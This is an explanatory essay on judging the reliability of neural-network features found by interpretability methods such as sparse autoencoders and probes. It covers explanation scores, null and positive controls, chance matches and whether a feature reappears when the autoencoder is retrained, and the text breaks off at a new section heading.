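# How much to trust a neural network feature found by a single interpretability method

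## What a feature is, how a method finds one, and what the report claims

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. Much of it is a search for *features*. A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own processing, that some internal pattern of activity supposedly represents. Researchers have reported features for curves, dog heads, apostrophes, legal citations and many other things. Many of these reports rely on a single method applied once to a single network, and it is not obvious how much to trust them.

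Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) on the activity of one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. An SAE is a much simpler network that rewrites that activity as a combination of learned components, or *latents*; theirs had 32,768. To find out what one latent responded to, they showed a larger language model snippets of text on which the latent was active. The larger model described it as "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations," such as the "U.S." in 410 U.S. 113. Using only this description, the larger model then sorted a mixed set of snippets by whether the latent was active on them. It got 86.5% right, which gives the latent a *detection score* of 0.865. The average for SAEs of this size was 0.72, and only a quarter of the descriptions scored above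 0.8.

The score is far from enough to show that Pythia-160M contains a detector for country names in Supreme Court citations and relies on it when continuing a legal text. Paulo and Belrose also retrained the SAE from a different random start, a test discussed later.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The numbers are the network's *activations*, and each slot in the list is a *neuron*. A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a new list for every token at every layer. Pythia is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each of its layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which transforms the numbers at each token separately. Both add their results to a running total, the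 *residual stream*. The SAE with the citation latent worked on the output of the sixth MLP.

Some neurons stand for nearly one thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one particular orientation. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It isn't detecting something subtle that these have in common, because images that the researchers generated to excite it contained whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things *polysemantic*, and most neurons in large language models seem to be of this kind.

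The usual response is to look at *directions* instead. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, say 0.8 of one neuron minus 0.6 of another. A single neuron is just the special case with all the weight in one place. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the idea down as follows. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, and each has its own direction W₁, W₂, …, then the layer's activations are

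x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Only this last step is linear. The feature itself can be a complicated function of the text, and "this is a Supreme Court citation" surely is one.

A layer with n dimensions can have at most n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time (80% sparsity), it stored four features as two opposed pairs. At 90% sparsity it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*, and it can cause interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength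 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each of its neighbours. If features are rarely active together, these errors seldom add up, and the network's non-linear steps can filter out small ones. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons has to use the same neurons for several features.

It is still a hypothesis that large language models work like this. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and that methods built to undo superposition can turn up interpretable features even where there is no superposition. There is also evidence that some features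 are curved or multi-dimensional shapes rather than single directions.

There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any concept a human could understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They leaned towards the last, while admitting that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. It is reasonable to want both properties, but this definition assumes the causal effect, which researchers should have to demonstrate. Under the looser definition at the start of this section, a feature can be present without the network using it.

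### What each method takes in and gives back

The simplest method is to run many images or passages of text through the network and look at those that most strongly activate a chosen neuron or direction. *Feature visualization* instead adjusts an artificial input, step by step, to increase the activation. Olah and colleagues see the two as complementary. Everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation, so the image shows what causes the neuron to fire. Real examples show what the neuron responds to in practice, and may reveal a second kind of trigger. Both methods need a person to interpret and name the results, and both provide evidence about what activates the neuron but little about its effect on the rest of the network.

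A *probe* works from the concept to the direction. The researcher collects labelled examples, for instance sentences with and without a court citation, records the activations h for each, and fits a simple classifier:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here ŷ is the predicted label, W and b are fitted numbers, and g turns the raw result into a prediction. The probe gives an accuracy and a direction, which is contained in W. It can only find what someone thought to label, and it may succeed by tracking something else that correlates with the label. As an example, Barez and colleagues mention word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

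SAEs need no labels, which explains much of their appeal. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did some of the early work on language models. An SAE has two halves. For a vector of activations x, the encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from the active latents:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

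x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix E has one row per latent, and a latent becomes active when x resembles its row closely enough. The matrix D has one column per latent, and this column, dⱼ for latent number j, is the latent's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is thus z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … plus a constant, which is the same form as the sum that Elhage and colleagues proposed for the network's own activations. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

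‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the activations of all the latents and multiplies the total by a constant λ. Every active latent therefore increases the loss, and most stay at zero for any given token. An SAE could shrink this penalty by making z tiny and the columns of D correspondingly long, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix for both halves of the SAE, transposed in one of them. Paulo and Belrose used a variant called TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero. This guarantees sparsity, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error.

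Neither loss measures whether a latent has a meaning or matches anything the network does. Researchers hope that if the network builds its activations from a few features at a time, the reconstruction with the lowest loss should use those same features. An SAE returns a dictionary of thousands of unlabeled directions.

*Interventions* start from a direction that one of the other methods has proposed. The researcher changes the activity along it and watches the output.

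- **Ablation** removes the latent's contribution, so that x becomes x − zⱼdⱼ. Cunningham and colleagues did this to a latent that was active on apostrophes, and the prediction that fell most was the letter "s", as in "let's".
- **Patching** copies activity from one run into another. In the same work the model read a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to somebody. The researchers recorded the latents on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place, then ran the original sentence while adding (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ for each chosen latent, where z̄ⱼ is its value in the Vanessa run. They measured how close the predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence.
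- **Steering** adds a chosen amount of a direction whatever the input is, so that x becomes x + αdⱼ.

### How a description gets its score

Nobody can read 32,768 latents by hand, let alone the millions in larger SAEs. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built the system that produced the citation description. It runs a large body of text through the network (ten million tokens in that paper) and records where each latent is active. A language model (Llama 3.1 70B) then writes a short description of the latent from 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. To test the description, a language model uses it to predict which new snippets activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose used 100 active and 100 inactive snippets per latent, so guessing would score 0.5, and 0.865 means 173 right answers out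 of 200.

Other scores give the model different tasks. *Fuzzing* marks particular tokens and has the model judge whether the marks are in the right place. A description that names the right word but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. *Simulation*, the oldest of these scores, has the model predict how strongly the latent activates on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

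Scores from different tests are not directly comparable. Cunningham and colleagues reported a score of 0.19 for a latent for "legal terms and court case references". That score is a correlation, so its no-information value is 0, compared with 0.5 for the measure that gave 0.865. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, tests each description on fourteen sequences, ten of them random. If the random ones are all inactive and the score is plain accuracy, a model that always answered "inactive" would score 0.71 without reading the description.

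The score of 0.865 shows that the description carries information about when the latent is active. Random guessing on 200 snippets would score 0.5, give or take about 0.035, and 0.865 is about ten times that margin above 0.5. Paulo and Belrose picked this latent as an example partly for its high score, but even the best of 32,768 random guessers would not come near 0.865.

It is harder to say how much information the description carries, because the score of 0.865 combines two kinds of error. The 27 mistakes could all be misses, snippets on which the latent was active although the description did not seem to fit. In that case, the description is correct but too narrow. The mistakes could also be evenly split, so that the description wrongly picked out about 13.5% of the inactive snippets. Inactive snippets are far more common in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues put active contexts at less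 than 0.01% of the total for a typical latent. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand of the passages the description picked out would activate the latent.

A description that is too narrow loses points on the active snippets, but one that is too broad may lose almost none if the inactive snippets are random text. If the larger model had written just "legal writing", its description would have covered every Supreme Court citation in the test, and random snippets would seldom have contained enough law to show that it was too broad. Paulo and colleagues list the choice of inactive examples among the things that need more work. They also found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations tend to fail on weaker ones, so their system samples from the whole range.

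Human ratings of 81 descriptions agreed moderately well with these scores, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing. However, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues that the scores measure a latent only indirectly, because choices made in generating the description can shift them. A low score may therefore come from a bad description rather than a bad latent.

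### The claims in a report

The statement "We found a feature for country names in Supreme Court citations" combines at least three claims, any one of which can be false while the other two are true.

The *existence* claim is that the latent picks out a distinct pattern of activity that the network learned. The alternative is that the latent is an *artifact*, something that the method, the data or the analysis produced. If the same analysis gave equally convincing latents on a *null model*, a system known to lack the feature, such as a network with random weights, that would count heavily against existence. The existence claim can be false even when a latent's description predicts its activity and removing it changes the network's behavior. Elhage and colleagues suggest that "cat" and "car" are two features, while "cat plus car" is only a mixture of them. Suppose an SAE returned a direction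 halfway between the two. The description "cats or cars" would predict its activity well, and removing it would disrupt the network's handling of both, but the network would have no third feature for the latent to represent. This is a practical concern because Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs with randomly fixed parts get nearly the same explanation scores as fully trained ones.

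Repeating the work can also help show whether a feature exists, but people use "replicated" to mean several different things. *Reproducibility* means that the same method finds the feature again when the random seed, the data or the settings change. *Robustness* means that methods which can fail in different ways all find the feature. *Recurrence* means that the feature appears in other networks, or in brains. A real feature could be reproducible and robust but exist in only one network.

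The *description* claim is that the pattern stands for what its label says. Counterexamples refute it. To test the citation latent's label, one would write Supreme Court citations, citations to other courts, and ordinary sentences about U.S. exports, and see which of them activate the latent. If the export sentences activate it as well as the citations do, the label is wrong, even if the pattern is real. A milder error is a label that is too broad, such as "apostrophes" for the apostrophe latent. That latent is active only on apostrophes, and removing it has the expected effect, but it is not active on *all* apostrophes. Cunningham and colleagues found other latents for those in "I'll" and "don't". Paulo and colleagues found a more extreme case in the model Gemma 2 9B. Activating one latent makes the model produce words related to reputation, yet the latent's detection score is only 0.6,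 and no simple description of the *input* fits it. The latent is easy to describe by its effect on the output, which the standard test does not measure.

The *use* claim is that the network's behaviour depends on the pattern. Information is *encoded* in a layer if someone can read it off the activations, and *used* if later computation acts on it. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing, which a probe can decode although nothing downstream draws on it. Such a pattern exists, and its label may be accurate, but the use claim about it is false. To test the claim for the citation latent, one would remove the latent while Pythia reads court opinions and see whether the predictions change. If they didn't, that would be evidence against use but not proof, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. The detection score has no bearing on use, because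 the detection test never alters Pythia's activity.

A stronger claim about the dictionary as a whole underlies many reports, that its latents are the units in which the network itself computes. Olah and colleagues proposed the general idea that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks", and labelled it speculative. The stronger claim would be weakened if two very different dictionaries rebuilt the activations equally well, or if a dictionary failed to recover the true units in a case where they are known. Korznikov and colleagues built such a case by making artificial activations from mixtures of 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Three of the four kinds of SAE they trained recovered only 7 to 9% of those directions, although the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth kind, TopK, which is the kind the citation latent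 comes from, recovered 43%.

The stronger claim can fail even if every latent passes every test. Barez and colleagues describe how a latent for "bank" in a small SAE may split, in a larger one, into a latent for investment banks and another for river banks. All three latents could exist, deserve their labels and affect the output, and it would still be unclear which dictionary, if either, contained the network's own units. They advise treating an SAE's dictionary as one workable approximation among possibly many. On that view, Pythia could have a real, correctly labelled and useful pattern for country names in citations, and an equally good dictionary of the same layer could have no entry for it.

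## Testing a method where the right answer is known

The citation latent's detection score of 0.865 would be easier to judge if we knew how often the same procedure gives such scores when there is nothing to find. Researchers cannot measure this on Pythia-160M because nobody has a list of its true features, but they can run the procedure on a system whose contents they already know. A *negative control* is a system that lacks the feature, such as a null model. A *positive control* is a system that has the feature, usually because someone put it there. A good method should find the feature only in the positive control.

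A method needs to pass both positive and negative controls, because one that always reported a feature would pass every positive control, and one that never reported a feature would pass every negative control. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) defines a test's null acceptance rate as the share of empty candidates it accepts, and its positive acceptance rate as the share of genuine ones it accepts. When a candidate passes the test, the odds that it is genuine are multiplied by the positive rate divided by the null rate. If a test accepts 80% of genuine features and 5% of empty ones, a pass multiplies the odds by 16. If it accepts 75% of empty ones instead, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.07, and the researcher learns almost nothing.

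A test can look sensible and still have a very high null acceptance rate. The same paper gives an example from physics. Researchers often simplify a complicated system by tracking fewer variables, and they require that the future values of these variables be predictable from their current values. Replacing the whole system with the number zero meets this requirement perfectly, because zero stays zero. This empty model passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

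### A dead salmon in a scanner

The best-known negative control in neuroscience is a brain scan of a dead salmon. Functional MRI measures a signal in small cubes of the brain (*voxels*), and researchers test whether the signal in each one changes with what the subject is doing. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations, with rest periods in between, and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. The analysis returned an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column.

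The threshold for an active voxel was p < 0.001, which means that a voxel with no real change has less than one chance in a thousand of passing. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass by luck. One standard correction limits the chance of even a single false positive anywhere in the scan, and another limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. The salmon had no active voxels with either limit set at 5%, or even 25%. Every major software package included such corrections, but 26% of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* reported results without them, as did 25 to 40% in four other journals.

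The dead salmon scan discredits the uncorrected procedure, but not human results that survive correction. It also can't show that the corrected procedure detects real brain activity. Showing that would require a positive control, a scan where brain activity is known to be present.

### Matches by luck

Searching an SAE's dictionary raises the same problem as searching a scan, with latents in place of voxels. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents deception. She writes 20 sentences, 10 of them deceptive, and looks for a latent that is active on exactly those 10. Now take a latent that has nothing to do with deception and is active on 10 of the 20 sentences at random. There are

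20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

ways to pick 10 sentences out of 20, so this latent has one chance in 184,756 of separating the two groups perfectly. If it were the only latent she had looked at, a perfect match would be very strong evidence.

But the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the model Llama-3-8B had 131,072 latents each. If every latent behaved like this one, independently of the others, the expected number of perfect matches would be

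131,072 / 184,756 ≈ 0.7

and the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 1/184,756)^131,072 ≈ 0.51.

So the researcher would have about an even chance of finding a flawless "deception latent" in a dictionary that contains no real one. If she also accepted latents that missed one deceptive sentence and included one honest one, another 10 × 10 = 100 patterns would qualify, and she should expect about 71 latents with 90% accuracy by chance.

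Chance matches could be rarer or more common in real dictionaries than in this one. Most real latents are active on far fewer than half of all sentences, and many overlap with each other, so there are fewer independent candidates. But researchers often try several layers, concepts and activation thresholds, and each choice adds to the number of attempts. The calculation shows that a perfect result on 20 sentences can mean very little when the researcher chose the latent because of that result, but it doesn't estimate how many published features are flukes.

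This problem is easy to correct. The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, and 0.05 / 131,072 is about 1 in 2.6 million. A perfect split of 20 sentences isn't rare enough to pass, so the researcher would need a perfect split of 24, which has a 1 in 2.7 million chance. Alternatively, she can choose the latent on one set of sentences and test it on a new set of 20, which a lucky latent has only a 1 in 184,756 chance of splitting perfectly. She must not report the accuracy on the original sentences as if she had picked the latent in advance. Bennett and colleagues treat this as a separate error from multiple comparisons, since it inflates the size of an effect even when the effect is real.

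The citation latent is less exposed to this problem because Paulo and Belrose started with the latent and tested a description of it, rather than starting with a concept and searching for a latent that fit. Neither remedy helps with errors that aren't due to chance. For example, if every deceptive sentence in both the old and new sets contained a denial, a latent for the word "not" could pass every time.

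### Four ways to fail, and a test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks can also produce spurious findings like the dead salmon result, and that multiple comparisons are the easy part of the problem. It distinguishes four kinds of failure. *Estimation error* includes noise from a particular random seed, dataset or setting, as well as errors from missing statistical corrections. The lucky latents above are an example. *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation the method allows fits badly, as would happen if a feature had a curved shape and the method could only return straight directions.

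*Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper works through a tiny circuit in which parts A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. Explaining the output by A alone or by B alone predicts it correctly for every input. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. An intervention that forces A on while the input is off turns the output on, which contradicts the explanation by B alone. The remaining failure is a *mismatch* between what a researcher measures and what she claims. For example, she may use a probe to read a concept from a layer, but that isn't evidence that the network computed the concept there.

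The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest of these problems. Its general recommendation is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and an explicit null model. To test a probe, one trains the same kind of probe on B copies of the network with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

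Twenty random copies are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048. The paper reports such a test with 100 random copies of the language model BERT. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained network, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did reliably better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

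BERT may still have information about sentiment. Even in a random network, a word such as "awful" has the same starting vector each time it appears, and a probe can presumably pick it up from the average over a review. Random guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for measuring what the network has learned. In a test on place names in Pythia-160M, a probe could account for about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude from the model's trained starting vectors alone. Passing these vectors through random layers reduced the figure to about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. That difference measures what the layers learned, and it is much smaller than the probe's score.

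Researchers used random networks as controls well before SAEs. Saliency maps are heat maps meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps could still look plausible after the classifier's weights were randomized. Around the same time, other researchers found that probes could recover linguistic information from randomized networks. In a *control task*, the researcher randomizes the labels instead of the network, giving each word an arbitrary label and training the probe to predict it. If the probe does as well as it did on the real labels, it can memorize each word's label, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

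### Explanation scores on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of control to SAEs and to the explanation scores behind reports like the one on the citation latent. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions:

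- the ordinary trained model;
- a model in which random numbers, with the same mean and variance as the originals, replaced all the weights, including the *embeddings*, the vectors with which the model starts for each token;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was at step 0, before any training;
- a noise control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token each time it occurred, so that a word never looked the same twice.

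They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, used Llama 3.1 70B to describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. They summarized the judgments as a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped, and only the noise control was near 0.5. Detection scores showed a similar pattern, as did the usual reconstruction measures, on which the randomized models were broadly closer to the trained model than to the noise control. The result held when Heap and colleagues used ten times as much training data on some of the models, and when they changed the dictionary size.

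There are exceptions. The randomized versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and randomized versions narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap for a model with a single layer, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess games considerably better with trained transformers than with random ones. For Pythia-160M, the model containing the citation latent, trained and randomized versions again had similar scores, although these SAEs read the residual stream rather than the output of an MLP.

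A latent's description can score well by naming the right word, even if it gets the meaning wrong. One latent in an untrained Pythia-6.9B was active on the word "papers", and its description mentioned written documents such as academic papers and court documents. But the passage that activated it most was about abrasive papers (sandpaper). Another latent was active on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. Both latents track a string of letters, regardless of its meaning.

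Heap and colleagues also measured this. For each latent, they took the passages that activated it most strongly and calculated what share pₜ of its total activation fell on each distinct token t. The *entropy* of these shares is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ.

A latent's entropy is zero if all its activation falls on one token, and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. A latent whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

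In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, entropy tended to be low, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is good, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy, and the explainer model could not describe its latents. High entropy together with a high explanation score was informative. In Pythia-6.9B, only the trained model had latents with both.

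The citation latent would probably have a low entropy, since it seems to be active only on the few tokens that make up "U.S.". It would differ from "papers" and "trainers" in being active on these tokens only in citations. A suitable null test would be to train the same SAE on randomized copies of Pythia-160M and look for a latent that separates "410 U.S. 113" from "U.S. exports". There might be one, because even random attention mixes in some information from the preceding tokens, and a number just before "U.S." is a strong clue. If such latents were common in random copies, the example would be poor evidence that Pythia learned anything from legal texts.

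### Structure that was already in the input

One reply to these results is that the SAEs may have been right about the random networks. Language has a lot of structure before any network touches it. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network that gives each word its own vector will tend to keep the words apart. Heap and colleagues show with a short derivation why this structure survives. Suppose the input is a sum of a few features, x = Dz plus a little noise, where z is mostly close to zero and D contains the directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

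Wx = (WD)z + W(noise).

This has the same form as before, with the same features z and new directions WD, so an SAE that recovers them has found real structure. In experiments with artificial data and word vectors, passing the input through a small random network made it easier to rebuild from a few latents, so random networks may also add sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more. The noise control had trained weights but no consistent word vectors, and its explanation scores were close to chance, which fits the reply well.

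The reply supports a description such as "active on the word *trainers*". It also supports half of the existence claim, that the activations contain a distinct pattern. It doesn't support the other half, that the network *learned* the pattern, because these networks had learned nothing. It is a separate question whether a trained network uses structure that it inherits from its input, and it may well do so.

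A test can reject every null model and still leave much of a claim open. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the researchers labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented where the latent was active, and accepted the latent if that token was more than four times as frequent there as usual. All 16 null candidates, including random directions and scrambled latents, failed this test. The researchers then removed the most strongly enriched latents one at a time. For 45% of those they could evaluate, removal damaged predictions of the labelled token significantly more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity. Enrichment is therefore informative, but more than half of the latents evaluated lacked this further support. Some of those may still be correctly labelled, since an ablation can miss a real effect.

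### Planted features

For a positive control, Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs a dictionary of exactly the right size and the right number of active latents, which isn't possible with a real network. In the easier of two versions, every direction was equally common, and the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The three other types accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, had a close match (a cosine above 0.8) for 3 of the 3,200. In the more realistic version, the most common directions were present in about 1 sample in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. In this version, described earlier, TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other types 7 to 9%.

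The recovered directions were almost all common ones, so the low percentages are less dramatic than they seem. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 7 to 9% of directions account for between 50 and 60% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore describe most of what happens in a layer while missing most of the features. This doesn't help someone looking for a feature that is rare in ordinary text, as Supreme Court citations are and *deception* might be. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a compatible result through theory and simulations. It finds that SAEs generally fail to recover all planted features unless these are extremely sparse.

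Korznikov and colleagues also ran a negative control with a real network and a defective SAE. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, while holding parts of each SAE at or near random values. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on the standard tests. The baselines scored 0.87 for explanations, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 for *sparse probing*, which measures how well single latents predict labelled concepts. For editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there, the baselines scored 0.73 against 0.72.

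The baseline that nearly matched on explanations and editing was only partly random. Each latent started in a random direction and could move during training, as long as its cosine with that starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a latent could reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting direction, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The latents could therefore turn substantially towards real features, though hardly ever far enough to count as a match by the 0.8 standard.

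SAEs whose directions could not change at all during training mostly did worse. One accounted for 58% of the variation in the activations, against 85% for its fully trained counterpart, and the editing scores for such SAEs were around 0.6. At one setting they matched fully trained SAEs on sparse probing, with a score of 0.70, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute partly to the chance matches in any very large dictionary. The experiment shows that the usual scores barely depend on whether a dictionary's directions are accurate, but not that random directions are as good as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues call it a critique of the evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

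The evaluations also need controls. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six scores from SAEBench, partly by checking whether they improve as an SAE trains. Two of them, which measure how probes respond to the removal of selected latents, got worse with training at some settings. Chanin also compared scores with the true quality of SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial activations with 16,384 planted features. The explanation score couldn't be tested this way because the planted features are random directions, with no meaning to describe in words. That score is very repeatable, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of only 0.004 over five repetitions on a real SAE, but the most direct kind of positive control isn't available for it.

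### Known concepts in real networks

Labelled text partly avoids this difficulty. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated more than 380,000 sentences with four known properties: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They ran these through Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B and compared how well SAEs and probes picked out each property. Probes did substantially better, except when two properties coincided almost completely in the training sentences. This is expected because probes are trained with the labels and SAEs aren't, but it means a probe is generally the better choice for someone who already knows what to look for.

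Most SAE latents were sensitive to a single property, so their labels would have been roughly right, but each property was spread over many latents. A classifier generally kept improving until it used about 10 of them. A report that presents one latent as *the* network's representation of past tense would then be wrong even if the latent responds to nothing else. Mueller and colleagues also found that steering the best latent for one property often changed others.

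Language models learn these properties anyway. To test for something unusual, researchers train a quirk into a model and check whether a method can find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the outcome depends strongly on how the quirk was trained in. A method may therefore succeed because of how the quirk was trained in, and may not do as well on features that arise in ordinary training.

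### A microprocessor as a positive control

The most complete positive control comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip fully, and a simulation gives the state of every wire and each of its 3,510 transistors. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

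Several methods gave misleading results. Five of the transistors examined responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as a neuron in the visual system might, but none has a direct role in setting it. A statistical method for inferring which regions influence which others got some connections right, such as the effect of the registers on the accumulator (both store numbers), but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

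Another analysis, like an SAE, rewrote the activity of all the transistors as a sum of a few learned components. Jonas and Kording compared these components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some components matched the processor's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The analysis had correctly found signals that the chip uses, but finding them did little to explain how the chip computes.

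Engineers designed the chip, so unlike a neural network it has no training history. The simulation also covered only the start of each game, and Jonas and Kording urge caution about generalizing from processors to brains. Still, the chip is in most respects easier to analyze, and there is little reason to expect a method that misleads on 3,510 transistors to be reliable on billions of parameters.

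Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, so a researcher could report a "Donkey Kong transistor" based on a sound experiment. The label would be wrong, because such a transistor performs a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that the other two games happened not to need while starting. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, so that the damage affected only one function at a time.

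## Whether the same method finds the feature again

The simplest check on a latent is to train the SAE again and look for the latent in the new dictionary. Paulo and Belrose did this for the SAE that contains the citation latent. They used the same layer of Pythia-160M and the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the *random seed*, which sets the SAE's initial weights. If the latent stands for something definite in the network, a second run should find it too.

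### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's latents come in no particular order. The citation latent is number 12,314 in the first dictionary, and number 12,314 in the second has no special connection to it. Researchers therefore compare directions. The cosine similarity of two directions d and d′ is

cos(d, d′) = d · d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a layer with 768 dimensions, like this one, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size.

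The next step is to pair each latent in the first dictionary with a different latent in the second. Paulo and Belrose used the *Hungarian algorithm*, which finds the pairing π with the largest total similarity:

cos(d₁, d′π(1)) + cos(d₂, d′π(2)) + …

If two latents in the first dictionary both resemble the same latent in the second, only one can be paired with it, and the other gets a worse match.

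They paired the latents twice, once using the decoder's directions, which determine what a latent adds to the reconstruction, and once using the encoder's, which determine when it is active. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Most pairs were either close or barely related. The result hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose dropped the one-to-one rule and compared each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary.

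The citation latent was not among the 42%. Its similarity to its partner, number 6,024, was 0.10. The partner's description was about single characters or short strings inside longer words, often in languages other than English. That description had a detection score of 0.56, barely better than guessing.

This result is worse than a typical unmatched latent would give, because Paulo and Belrose searched the low-similarity pairs for one with a high score in the first run and a low score in the second. The cosine of 0.10 also makes the failure look worse than it was. Even in a dictionary of 32,768 random directions, the one nearest to the citation latent would have a cosine of about 0.15, so the second dictionary very probably had a closer latent that the algorithm had paired with another one. It would be unusual for that closer latent to have a cosine above 0.7, though, because the one-to-one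 rule made little difference overall.

### Some latents nearly always return

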